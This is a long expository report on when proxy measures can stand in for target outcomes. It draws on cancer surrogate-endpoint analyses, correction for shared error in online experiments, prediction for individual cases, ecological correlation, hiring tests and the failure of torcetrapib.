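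Suppose that past cancer trials show that a treatment which prevents relapse in an extra 10% of patients prevents death in an extra 5%, on average. The slope is then 0.5. Suppose too that the line passes through zero and that the true effects on deaths scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If a new treatment reduces relapses by a, the 95% prediction interval for the reduction in deaths is:

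0.5a ± 1.96 × 0.04

The lower end of the interval is above zero only if 0.5a is more than 0.078, so a has to be more than about 0.16, or 16 percentage points. A treatment that cuts relapses by 10 points is predicted to cut deaths by 5 points, but the interval runs from 2.8 points more deaths to 12.8 points fewer. A treatment that cuts relapses by 20 points is above the threshold, and its interval runs from 2.2 to 17.8 points fewer deaths.

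This calculation assumes that the evaluator knows the line exactly and has measured the new treatment's effect on relapses without error. In practice, according to Molenberghs, the prediction has three sources of uncertainty:

prediction variance ≈ error in the new trial + error in the fitted line + (1 − R²) × variance of the target effects

Suppose the new trial measures the reduction in relapses with a standard error of 3 points, and the height of the line is uncertain by another 2 points. The threshold then rises from 16 to about 18 points. Running more and larger trials can shrink the first two terms, but the third remains however much data the evaluator collects.

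Unlike R², the threshold doesn't depend on how much the effects of past treatments varied. With the line and scatter in this example, R² would be 0.5 if the treatments' effects on relapse had a standard deviation of 8 points, and 0.8 if it were 16 points. The threshold is 16 points in both cases, because a given effect on relapses predicts the effect on deaths equally well. An evaluator can also compare the threshold with what treatments achieve. If no drug of this kind has ever cut relapses by more than 12 points, the proxy alone is unlikely to be enough to predict a benefit with this much confidence.

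### Two measures in breast cancer

Many breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. If a pathologist then finds no cancer left in the tissue the surgeon removes, the patient has had a *pathological complete response*. In an analysis of 12 trials that Buyse and colleagues discuss in their review, patients with a complete response had relapses, deaths and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably produce fewer of those events.

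Buyse and colleagues contrast this with *disease-free survival*, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. They had tested it as a proxy for overall survival in early HER2-positive breast cancer, in which the tumour has too much of the growth-promoting protein HER2. The trials tested anti-HER2 drugs given after surgery.

| | Complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Survival without relapse or similar events | Overall survival |
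| Trials (patients) | 12 (11,955) | 8 (21,480) |
| Association across patients | Hazard ratio 0.44 | Correlation 0.90 |
| Trial-level R² (95% interval) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

With an R² of 0.03, knowing a treatment's effect on complete response reduces the typical error in predicting its effect on the target by less than 2%. With an R² of 0.85, the error falls by about 60%.

Critics of the first analysis objected that it had only 12 trials, mixed types of breast cancer and compared very different treatments. Some argued that the association across patients was enough to accept complete response as a proxy. Buyse and colleagues reject that argument regardless of the analysis's limitations, because factors that make a tumour likely to disappear can also make the patient likely to live. Even the upper end of the interval, 0.25, would be a weak relation.

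They think the most important reason for such failures may be that doctors act on the proxy. A patient whose tumour has not disappeared may get more aggressive treatment after surgery. Suppose that one drug clears the tumour in 50% of patients and another in 30%, and that 10% of patients relapse if the tumour has gone and 30% if it has not. The relapse rate is then 20% with the first drug and 24% with the second. If extra treatment halves the relapse rate among patients whose tumours remain, the rates become 12.5% and 13.5%. Complete response still predicts which patients will relapse, but the difference between the drugs has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 1.

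This comparison favored disease-free survival in some ways. Disease-free survival counts deaths as well as relapses, so it partly overlaps with its target. The trials also tested similar drugs, and the analysis left out one trial with an outlying result. In trials like these, though, using disease-free survival could save years, because 20% of these patients relapse or die within about 6 years, while it takes about 13 years for 20% to die.

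The US Food and Drug Administration accepts complete response as grounds for *accelerated approval*, which lets a drug reach patients early, but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Buyse and colleagues find this position ambiguous because nobody has shown that complete response works as a proxy across trials, but they consider it clinically tenable.

### Grading the evidence in colorectal cancer

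R² is an estimate and can change as trials accumulate. When only one family of drugs was available to patients with advanced colorectal cancer after their cancer progressed, progression-free survival looked like an almost perfect proxy for overall survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials with 1,744 patients. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients gave an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the fall to the growing choice of treatments after progression, which can affect how long patients live without affecting progression-free survival.

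*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) offers a way to grade analyses that test a proxy against past trials. Each analysis gets a letter, A or B, for the quality of its data source, and points for its evidence. The trial-level association is worth up to 8 points, the number of trials up to 4, and the association across individual patients up to 2. The remaining points depend on how similar the patients' disease was and how uniformly the trials defined their endpoints.

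Two reviewers independently graded 18 articles, which contained 39 evaluations of 12 different proxies for overall survival. The grades ranged from B6 to A23. Only disease-free survival, in patients with stage II or III colon cancer, consistently did well:

| Proxy for overall survival | Grades | Median trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival | A18 or better | 0.92 |
| Progression-free survival | B6 to A15 | 0.55 |
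| Response rate (share of patients whose tumours shrink) | B6 to A13 | 0.33 |

The grade makes it harder to mistake a high R² from a few ill-matched trials for strong evidence. However, it combines how strong the relation is with how well researchers have studied it. A large, careful analysis that showed a proxy to be useless would lose most of the 8 points for association and could get a similar grade to a poor analysis of a good proxy. A reader deciding whether to abandon a proxy or study it further needs to see the separate scores.

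### When the same users supply both measures

Online companies can apply the two-stage method to far more experiments than cancer researchers can, but the effects in online experiments are usually tiny. A company estimates an experiment's effects on the proxy and the target from the same users, which creates a statistical problem that tiny effects make much worse.

Suppose a website randomly assigns users to two groups and shows both the same pages. By chance, one group will contain slightly more of the keen customers, who click more and buy more, so the experiment will seem to have raised both clicks and purchases. If the site repeats this experiment many times, the estimated effects on clicks and purchases will correlate as strongly as clicks and purchases do across users, even though none of the experiments had any effect.

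In real experiments, this chance error adds to the true effects. If n users are split evenly between two groups, then on average:

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance across users

(Covariance is correlation before dividing by the standard deviations, so it can be added up in this way.) A made-up example shows how much the extra term can matter. Suppose clicks and purchases have a correlation of 0.5 across users, while the site's changes tend to raise one at the expense of the other, so that their true effects have a correlation of −0.5. Each experiment has a million users. The table measures effects in thousandths of a standard deviation across users:

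| | True effects | Chance error | Estimated effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, clicks | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Variance, purchases | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Covariance | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Correlation | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The company would conclude that changes that raise clicks also tend to raise purchases, when the opposite is true. Running more experiments of the same size would make it more confident in the wrong answer. Larger experiments help. The estimated correlation would be −0.3 with 16 million users per experiment and −0.46 with 100 million.

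In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, a paper from Netflix, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) correct the problem by subtracting the middle column of such a table from the last. A company can estimate the error very precisely because it can measure how two metrics vary together across its entire user base. The correction assumes that this relation is the same in every experiment and in both groups. If it isn't, Bibaut and colleagues suggest a slower method that goes through the users one at a time and compares each user's result with the effect estimated from everyone else in the experiment, so that no user's chance variation affects both sides of the comparison.

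They tried the correction on 96 comparisons from Netflix experiments, using one short-term and one long-term metric. When they kept only one million users from each experiment, the uncorrected slope was about 50% larger than with 15 million. The correction reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63%. They measured that error against their corrected estimate from the full experiments. The test therefore shows that the correction makes estimates more consistent across sample sizes, but it can't show that the estimate from the full experiments is right.

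Changes may also affect the target directly, without going through the proxy. If those direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the proxy, the corrected slope still correctly measures how much of the benefit passes through the proxy, but a forecast for a new experiment will leave out that experiment's own direct effect.

### Why the error can help with ranking

Correcting the slope does not necessarily help a company choose between proxies. In the example from Provenzano at the start of this report, this shared error made the better of two candidate metrics easier to identify. The better candidate was also more closely tied to the target across customers, so the error inflated its score more. Subtracting the error removes that advantage but not the noise from having a limited number of experiments.

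To find out whether real metrics behave like this, Provenzano needed a measure of agreement without the shared error. He randomly split each experiment's customers in half, then estimated the effect on the candidate proxy from one half and the effect on the target from the other. The two estimates came from different people, so their chance errors were unrelated. Using this method, he found the rank correlation of 0.65 between the association across customers and the agreement across experiments. This evidence is weaker than it would be from 69 separate metrics, because 55 of the 69 candidates were combinations of the other 14. With those 14 alone, the rank correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

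Provenzano then simulated archives like the real one, in which he knew the correct order. Ranking candidates by their uncorrected correlations put 82% of pairs in the right order. The corrected slope of Bibaut and colleagues ordered 73% correctly, even though Provenzano supplied the exact size of the error to subtract. When he removed the shared error from the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60% and the corrected slope stayed at about 72%. The uncorrected method had done well because the shared error contained useful information. A milder correction, which adjusted only for noise in the proxy and did not remove the shared error, did best in the original simulation, at 85%.

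These results require that the metrics most closely tied to the target across customers also tend to be the ones whose effects track it across experiments. That would not hold in the clicks example, where keeping the error would make a harmful proxy look good. The target must also be noisy. Provenzano's target was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks, and only about 10% of the variation in its measured effects was real. By his reconstruction, at least 97% was real in the simulations of Bibaut and colleagues.

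The uncorrected method does better only if the archive is also small relative to the noise. At Provenzano's noise level, the corrected slope never overtook it in archives of up to 1,000 experiments. When 60% of the variation was real, the corrected slope was ahead by the time the archive reached 262 experiments, and when 95% was real, by the time it reached 50.

Provenzano also ranked candidate proxies on half of the real experiments, then used the other half to check how much profit decisions based on each proxy would have brought. The uncorrected ranking correlated with these profits at 0.25 and the corrected slope at 0.21, a gap that could easily be chance. Across seven methods, though, the order of the gaps closely matched the simulation's prediction. He made each decision on one set of customers and measured its profit on another. When he used the same customers for both, the uncorrected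 ranking's correlation rose to 0.56, so a company that checks its proxies in this obvious way can greatly overestimate how good they are.

The two papers are compatible because they solve different problems. A company that wants to predict the size of an effect, or calculate a surrogate threshold effect, needs the right slope and should correct for shared error. A company that wants a shortlist of proxies may do better without the full correction, if Provenzano's conditions hold in its own data.

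### Does direction matter more than correlation?

If an evaluator only needs to decide whether to launch a change, even the right slope may be more than she needs. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score for proxies that takes this into account. It combines three quantities:

score = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

C is the effect-level correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments where the proxy and target move in the same direction. F, the "fragility rate", is the share of user groups where the proxy moves opposite to the overall target. For example, a proxy might rise among new users and fall among heavy ones. F is meant to detect such differences when an average hides them.

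Amudala tested the score on data from Criteo, an advertising company, and KuaiRec, a dataset from a short-video platform. The best proxies on each gave these results:

| | Criteo | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated experiments | 50 | 30 |
| Effect-level correlation | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Same direction as target (D) | 100% | 97% |
| Fragility rate (F) | 13% | 68% |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Launch decisions based on these proxies matched those based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time, averaged over both datasets, even though the correlations were modest. Amudala concludes that good decisions depend mainly on agreement in direction rather than on the size of the correlation.

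The test gives this conclusion almost no support. The 50 Criteo experiments are random slices of a single advertising trial, so they all have the same true effect and differ only by chance. The long-term effect was positive in all 50, so any proxy that always rose would score 100% on direction, and one did so despite a correlation of about −0.16. On KuaiRec, the long-term effect was positive in 29 of the 30 simulated experiments. Following the best proxy would have meant launching all 30, which is the same as launching everything without looking at any data.

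The Criteo correlation of 0.42 isn't informative either. If the true effect is the same in every slice, any correlation between estimates across slices comes from the chance error that Bibaut and colleagues subtract. Amudala acknowledges that random slices don't capture the variety of real experiments. He also reports that using correlation alone led to the same choice of proxy on both datasets, and the same rate of correct decisions.

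A fair test of direction must include treatments that fail as well as treatments that work. In the AIDS trials that Fleming and DeMets collected, the CD4 cell count improved with the successful treatments, but it also improved in most of the trials where treatment did not help. Anyone who saw only the successful treatments would have thought the count was an excellent guide.

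## How much can a proxy say about one case or a few?

Even if a fund uses a well-tested proxy to judge a single project, the project's outcome can fall well above or below the regression line. The likely size of that gap depends on the *residual spread*, which is how much the target varies among cases with the same proxy value.

### The spread that remains

The residual spread follows from r². In the invented fund, return and jobs have a correlation of 0.60, so the regression line removes 36% of the squared error and leaves 64%. Taking the square root turns squared jobs back into jobs:

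residual spread = √(1 − r²) × spread of the target

The standard deviation of the number of jobs is 19.4 across all projects. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so the standard deviation among projects with the same return is 0.8 × 19.4, or 15.5. Using the proxy therefore reduces the typical error by only 20%. Even at a correlation of 0.9, which very few evaluators can hope for, the remaining standard deviation is 44% of the original.

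If the scatter follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 95% of cases fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction. If the fund knows nothing about a project, it could expect the project to create between 12 and 88 jobs. Knowing that the project has a return of 10% narrows the range to between 26 and 86.

Piaget-Rossel and Rousson (2024), in *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction*, suggest that researchers should routinely report how much a predictor narrows this range. A correlation of 0.5 narrows it by 13%, and a correlation of 0.87 halves it. They illustrate this with the heights of 1,078 English fathers and their grown sons, which have a correlation of 0.50. If a father is 160 cm tall, his son should be between 156.2 and 180.5 cm. If the father is 180 cm tall, the range is 166.5 to 190.7 cm. The two ranges overlap by 14 cm, even though the fathers differ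 by 20 cm. The ranges are no wider than they need to be, since 95.4% of the sons fell inside the range predicted from their father's height.

### Choosing between two cases

An evaluator often only needs to know which of two cases is better. The earlier picture of variables as arrows gives the odds. With a correlation of 0.5, the arrows for the proxy and the target are 60 degrees apart. If both variables are normally distributed, the difference between two randomly chosen cases is equally likely to point in any direction. The first case has the higher proxy value if that direction is within 90 degrees of the proxy's arrow, and the higher target value if it is within 90 degrees of the target's arrow. These two half-circles overlap except for two wedges of 60 degrees each, which together make up a third of the full circle. So the case with the higher proxy value is the worse one a third of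 the time. For any correlation:

chance that the higher proxy value marks the better case = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula also follows from a standard result in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010). Two normal variables with correlation r are both above average with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). They are both below average equally often, so they fall on the same side of average with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, credits the psychologist William Dunlap with proposing the formula in 1994 as a plainer way to express a correlation.

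| Correlation | Variance explained | Residual spread, as a share of the original | Chance of picking the better of two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.87 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.80 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.44 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.31 | 90% |

In the fund's table, the project with the higher return created more jobs in 30 of the 45 possible pairs (67%), with one pair tied. According to Kennaway's *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction* (1998), the fund would need a correlation of 0.988 to choose correctly 95% of the time. Kennaway contrasts this with a survey of 281 correlations from sociology papers, only two of which were above 0.6.

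These are averages over all pairs. An evaluator can be more confident when the proxy values are far apart. If two of the fund's projects have returns one point apart, the one with the higher return has a 55% chance of creating more jobs. For a gap of 12 points, the widest in the table, the chance is 95%.

The same is true when an evaluator compares a single case with the average. To be 95% sure that a project will create more jobs than average, the fund would need to see a return above 16.5%. To be 95% sure that it will create fewer, the fund would need to see a loss. Fewer than 3% of projects would have returns that extreme. Kennaway calculates that the share is below 0.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and below 50% even at 0.9.

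Cases in the middle are the hardest to judge. If a project's return is exactly average, the best prediction is an average number of jobs, which the fund would have guessed without knowing the return. Mõttus simulated this in *Does a correlation say anything about an individual?* by dividing people into thirds on each of two measures. At a correlation of 0.60, about 60% of those in the top third on one measure were also in the top third on the other. At 0.30, which psychologists consider fairly strong, people in the middle third on one measure were almost equally likely to be in any third on the other. Gardner and Neufeld similarly found in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual* that for the middle 80% of people, raising the correlation from 0.10 to 0.50 improved individual predictions only a little.

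Two proxies that are equally accurate on average can also give opposite answers about the same case. The Hospitalist describes a patient whose risk of coronary heart disease was near the 99th percentile according to one genetic score and at the very bottom according to another, though both scores were about equally accurate across the population. If two tests each classify 30 out of 40 people correctly, they can disagree about 20 of them, because each may be wrong about a different 10. Similarly, two proxies that each have a correlation of 0.60 with the target can have a correlation with each other as low as −0.28, by the range formula given earlier for three variables.

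### What averaging does

Errors on individual cases partly cancel out when an evaluator only needs the average. If the errors are independent, the error in the average of n cases is the residual spread divided by √n. With a correlation of 0.60 and 100 projects, the error is 0.8 ÷ 10, or 0.08 standard deviations. The fund would be off by about 1.5 jobs per project, compared with 15.5 for a single project. Kennaway gives the example of a casino, which doesn't need to care how any particular bet turns out.

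Averaging does nothing about an error that all the cases share. Suppose the true regression line for the new projects is 0.2 standard deviations lower than the fund believes, perhaps because they are in a country where it has never worked. The table shows the typical error in the average, in standard deviations of the target:

| Number of projects | Error if the line is right | Error if the line is off by 0.2 |
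|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The shift hardly matters for a single project, but for 100 projects it is the main source of error and leaves the fund nearly 400 jobs short of its forecast. Averaging also removes less error when projects share some of it, for instance because a recession hits many of them at once. If the errors of any two projects have a correlation of just 0.1, the error in the average over 100 projects is 0.26 instead of 0.08.

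Averaging also doesn't raise the correlation if the groups are formed at random. Suppose the fund randomly assigns its projects to portfolios of 100. The average return, the average number of jobs and the error in predicting one from the other all vary only a tenth as much between portfolios as they did between projects. The correlation is therefore still 0.60, and the portfolio with the higher average return has the higher average number of jobs only 70% of the time. The fund can forecast each portfolio's average number of jobs quite precisely, but the differences between portfolios have shrunk as much as the error, so the added precision doesn't make it easier to tell which portfolio is better.

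Returns are a more reliable guide to which of two portfolios will create more jobs, when the portfolios differ in returns by design, than to which of two projects will. A project that returns 10% has a 71% chance of creating more jobs than one that returns 6%. A portfolio of 100 projects that averages 10% is almost certain to create more jobs than one of the same size that averages 6%, provided that the same line relates returns to jobs in both.

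### Groups that form on their own

Most groups that evaluators compare, such as countries, industries or schools, did not form at random, so the correlation between their averages can differ greatly from the correlation between individuals, or even have the opposite sign.

Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, demonstrated this with the US census of 1930. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the country, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a small positive correlation across individuals. Across states, the correlation was strongly negative:

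| | Individuals | 48 states | 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth and illiteracy | 0.12 | −0.53 | −0.62 |
| Being Black and illiteracy | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The sign of the correlation can flip if immigrants settle mainly where the rest of the population is well educated. Suppose that in one state 20% of people are foreign-born, and 6% of them are illiterate, compared with 1% of everyone else. In another state 2% are foreign-born, and 12% of them are illiterate, compared with 7% of everyone else. Immigrants are more likely to be illiterate in both states, but the overall illiteracy rate is 2.0% in the state with the larger share of immigrants and 7.1% in the other.

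Robinson showed that the group and individual correlations can be equal only if the average correlation within groups is at least as high as the correlation in the whole population. Random groups meet this condition because each resembles the whole population. Robinson thought real areas practically never do, since people in the same area tend to be alike. He concluded that researchers cannot use group correlations in place of individual ones. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, agrees but allows for "very rare situations" in which group data are enough.

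Group correlations are still right for questions about groups. *Ecological Correlation* cites the psychologists Lubinski and Humphreys, who argued in 1996 that anyone who wants to predict how groups will do should correlate their averages. A development bank choosing between countries could use a correlation between country averages, while one choosing between projects in one country needs the correlation within that country.

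The same problem arises when the "group" is one person or project measured many times. Discover's *Psychology, Neuroscience* describes a study in which researchers questioned participants repeatedly every day for a month. The correlation between depressed mood and worry was around 0.7 across people, but much lower within the same person over time.

### What a few cases reveal about the correlation

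So far, the fund has known its correlation exactly, but in practice it has to estimate it. The usual way to find a 95% interval converts r to a scale on which the error is roughly normal and has the same size whatever the true correlation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.60, z is 0.69. With 20 cases the standard error is 0.24, so the 95% interval for z is 0.22 to 1.17. Converted back, the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.21 to 0.82. At the lower end, the proxy picks the better of two cases 57% of the time, little better than chance, and at the upper end 81% of the time. With 100 cases the interval for the correlation is 0.46 to 0.71, and with 200 it is 0.50 to 0.68.

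A correlation that is clearly above zero can still be useless for prediction. Kennaway points out that researchers can publish a correlation once they are confident it isn't zero, but someone who wants to make predictions needs to know the lowest value it is likely to have.

Uncertainty about the line also makes predictions for single cases less precise. The range of 26 to 86 jobs for a project with a 10% return assumed that the fund knew the line and the scatter exactly. If the fund estimated both from ten projects, the range becomes 14 to 98.

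### Why the same proxy can have different correlations

A correlation also depends on which cases are in the sample. Suppose the fund selects projects in a way that halves the spread of their returns. Each extra point of return still goes with 3 more jobs, and projects with the same return still differ by 15.5 jobs. But the part of the variation in jobs that goes with return has a standard deviation of only 5.8 jobs, down from 11.6. The total spread is now √(5.8² + 15.5²), or 16.6, and the correlation is 5.8 ÷ 16.6, or 0.35. In general, if the spread of the proxy changes by a factor of u:

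new correlation = ur ÷ √(1 − r² + u²r²)

This is *range restriction*, and it partly explains why the correlation was only 0.06 among the fund's five projects with the highest returns. Their returns varied about half as much as those of all ten, which by the formula should lower the correlation from 0.60 to 0.34. The rest of the drop is chance, since five projects are too few to give a stable correlation.

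Conversely, if the fund doubles the spread of returns by adding some spectacular successes and failures, the correlation rises to 0.83, but the fund still can't predict jobs from returns any more accurately than before. A high correlation from a sample of extreme cases is therefore a poor guide to how well the proxy will distinguish between similar cases.

An evaluator who knows the spread of proxy scores among all applicants can use the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those selected. The estimate assumes that the line relating proxy to outcome stays straight, and the scatter around it stays the same, in the range where nobody was selected. The evaluator can't check this because they have no outcomes from that range.

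Noisy measurement lowers a correlation too, which statisticians call *attenuation*. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance that is not measurement error. If the errors are random and unrelated to each other:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of target)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.75, a true correlation of 0.60 appears as 0.45. Researchers often divide by the square root of the product of the reliabilities to recover the 0.60. An evaluator can fairly correct for errors in the job records, which make the proxy look worse than it is, and this gives 0.52. But errors in the return are part of the proxy the fund actually uses, so the fund could reach 0.60 only by measuring returns perfectly. Mõttus notes that correcting for measurement error may raise a correlation, but the error makes it even harder to apply that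 correlation to an individual.

### When a few successes make up most of the total

Kennaway doesn't expect other distributions to change his conclusions about individual predictions much. Conclusions about averages depend more on the distribution, because a few enormous successes can account for most of the total.

Suppose the fund adds an eleventh project, which creates 1,000 jobs. The correlation across all eleven projects is 0.46 if the new project's return is 14%, 0.04 if it is 8%, and −0.39 if it is 2%, even though the other ten projects are unchanged. A correlation from such data mostly depends on one case, and the interval formula above doesn't account for this because it assumes normal distributions. Using ranks instead of job numbers would make the result more stable, but it would rank the 1,000-job project only one place above the project with 82.

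Large portfolios also help less when most of the benefit comes from rare successes. Suppose each project has a 1% chance of creating 5,000 jobs and otherwise creates 20. The long-run average is about 70 jobs per project, but 37% of 100-project portfolios contain no big success and average 20, while 18% contain exactly two and average 120. The fund then mainly needs to know whether its proxy can identify the rare successes, and it may have seen only one or two of them.

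### Weak predictors in hiring

Taylor and Russell (1939) argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* that a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 is more useful than these figures might suggest. They worked at the Western Electric Company and thought that measures based on the residual spread had made employers too pessimistic about hiring tests. By those measures, a test with a correlation of 0.5 was only 13% as good as a perfect one.

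Taylor and Russell asked instead what share of the people hired would turn out to be satisfactory. That depends on the correlation, on how many applicants would be satisfactory anyway, and on how selective the employer can be. Suppose half of all applicants would be satisfactory, the test has a correlation of 0.50 with performance, and the employer hires the top 30%. Then 74% of those hired will be satisfactory. For 1,000 applicants, this gives:

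| | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 222 | 78 | 300 |
| Rejected | 278 | 422 | 700 |

Hiring 300 people at random would have produced 150 satisfactory employees, so the test adds 72. If the employer hires only the top tenth, 84% will be satisfactory. An employer who has to hire nearly everyone gains almost nothing, even from a perfect test. The calculation assumes that applicants resemble the existing staff on whom the employer tried the test. It also counts a barely satisfactory employee the same as an excellent one.

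Taylor and Russell use the same normal model as Kennaway and don't contradict him. The employer benefits from the average result over hundreds of decisions, as a casino does. An applicant gets only one decision, and 40% of those the test rejects would have done the job well.

Their tables also cover cases where success is rare. Suppose only 5% of applicants would succeed, the test correlates 0.60 with performance, and the employer picks the top 5%. Of the 50 people picked from 1,000, about 15 will succeed, compared with two or three if the employer chose at random. An investor looking for rare successes might be happy with that, but someone vouching for any one of the 50 would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

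## What happens when the case is of a new kind?

An employer who uses Taylor and Russell's hiring tables assumes that new applicants resemble the staff on whom the test was tried. More generally, an evaluator who relies on a proxy assumes *comparability*, which means that the relation between proxy and target is the same in the new case as in the cases where the evaluator learned it. If an employer tries a test on clerks and then uses it to hire engineers, high scorers may do no better than low scorers, even though the correlation among clerks was real.

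*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives a formal version of this condition, called comparability, from work by Athey and colleagues on predicting long-term effects. Among cases with the same proxy values and background characteristics, the distribution of the target must be the same in the past data and the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that the surrogacy condition has the same form, but it requires the relation between proxy and target to be the same for treated and untreated cases.

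One condition can hold without the other. Consider the invented arrhythmia drug without its toxic effect. In the original patients, 10% of those with an arrhythmia died and 2% of the others, so cutting the arrhythmia rate from 40% to 10% prevented 24 deaths per 1,000. Suppose that doctors then give the drug to younger patients, and that only 4% of those with an arrhythmia die, compared with 2% of the others. The drug still works entirely through arrhythmia, but its effect on deaths is now:

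(4% − 2%) × (10% − 40%) = −0.6 points

It prevents 6 deaths per 1,000 instead of 24. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) includes a similar case, where surrogacy holds within the experiment but the prediction is biased because the relation fitted to past data doesn't carry over.

Past data cannot prove comparability. The original trial had no young patients, so its results would have been the same if arrhythmia were harmless in the young. Repeating it with a million more older patients wouldn't help. The new trial's proxy results don't help either, because arrhythmia falls from 40% to 10% whatever the death rates are. A newly trained AI model is also a new case in this sense. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) proposes a direct test of comparability, but any direct test needs some target outcomes from the new setting, and evaluators often use a proxy because they have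 none.

The intervention can also change the relation between the proxy and the outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) warns of this problem when customers' early behaviour is used to predict later revenue. For example, customers who stay for three months because of a discount may leave sooner than past customers who stayed for three months at full price.

### What can support comparability

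An evaluator who can't prove comparability can still have good reasons to expect it, such as a known mechanism. If researchers know why a change in the proxy leads to a change in the target, they can check whether each step still happens in the new case. However, this check doesn't cover any effects of a new treatment that don't run through the proxy.

Another reason is that the relation has stayed the same across very different classes of intervention. Weir and Taylor describe a ranking of evidence in which the top level requires randomised trials in the same disease, at the same stage of treatment, with the same class of treatment and the same comparison treatment, so evidence from a different class may not qualify. Under technical advice to NICE, which assesses treatments for Britain's health service, anyone who applies a proxy to a new class of treatment or a new mechanism should give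 "thorough justification".

An evaluator with trials from several classes can run a *leave-one-class-out test*. She removes every trial of one class, fits the line to the rest, predicts the effects in the missing class, and repeats this for each class. Removing one trial at a time is too easy a test, because the line is still fitted to other trials of the same class.

Suppose that effects on the target vary around the line with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point among trials of the same class, and that class averages vary around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the evaluator already has many trials of a class, she can correct for that class's average deviation from the line, and her typical error for another trial of the class is about 1 point. She can't make that correction for a new class, so her typical error is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points. She also knows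 much less about the spread between classes than she might expect from the number of trials, since forty trials of four classes give her only four class averages from which to estimate it.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* reports that fitting the line to the averages of whole experiments relaxes the assumption somewhat. Variation among individuals can then differ between experiments, as long as the averages stay related in the same way. The method needs at least as many past experiments as there are early time points in the prediction, and usually many more.

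### Torcetrapib

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle. People with more cholesterol in low-density particles (LDL) have more heart disease, and people with more in high-density particles (HDL) have less. The drug torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL, so it raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol.

The idea had genetic support. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) describes a study of 58,469 people, 60 of whom had a variant that disables one copy of the CETP gene. Carriers had more HDL cholesterol, less LDL cholesterol and 30% lower odds of coronary heart disease.

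LDL also had an excellent record as a proxy. One pooled analysis of statins, the standard drugs for lowering LDL, drew on 170,000 participants in 26 randomised trials. Armitage and colleagues give the rule that for every 40 mg/dl a drug lowers LDL, the risk of heart attack, of the most common kind of stroke and of surgery to reopen arteries falls by about a quarter after the first year.

The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib in 15,067 people at high risk. All of them took a statin, and a random half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group. But 93 people in that group died, compared with 59 on the statin alone, and the trial stopped after a median of 550 days instead of the planned four and a half years.

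According to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), LDL was about 22 mg/dl lower in the torcetrapib group than in the comparison group. By the statin rule, that should have reduced major events by about 15%. Instead, 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had a major event, compared with 5.0% of the comparison group, and the estimated risk was 25% higher.

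Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, independently of its effect on cholesterol. Systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) rose by 5.4 mm Hg with torcetrapib and 0.9 without it. Armitage and colleagues think this probably outweighed any benefit from the cholesterol changes. But the American College of Cardiology reports that 1.5% of patients whose pressure rose by 2.5 mm Hg or less died, compared with 0.9% of those whose pressure rose by more. That comparison isn't randomised, because it groups patients by a change that happened after treatment began, so it doesn't rule out harm from blood pressure. Deaths were more common among patients with larger changes in potassium and bicarbonate, which may point to aldosterone, a salt-regulating hormone that torcetrapib increased. The trial's investigators concluded that they did not know the mechanism and could not rule out harm from blocking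 CETP itself.

Genetic support for the mechanism and dozens of trials supporting the proxy therefore didn't protect patients from a drug that also had a harmful side effect. A leave-one-class-out test on statins and other earlier drugs could have shown how much classes usually differ, but not that this class contained a drug with this side effect. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* later analyzes blood samples from 494 of the participants to see whether changes in blood proteins could have forecast the harm.

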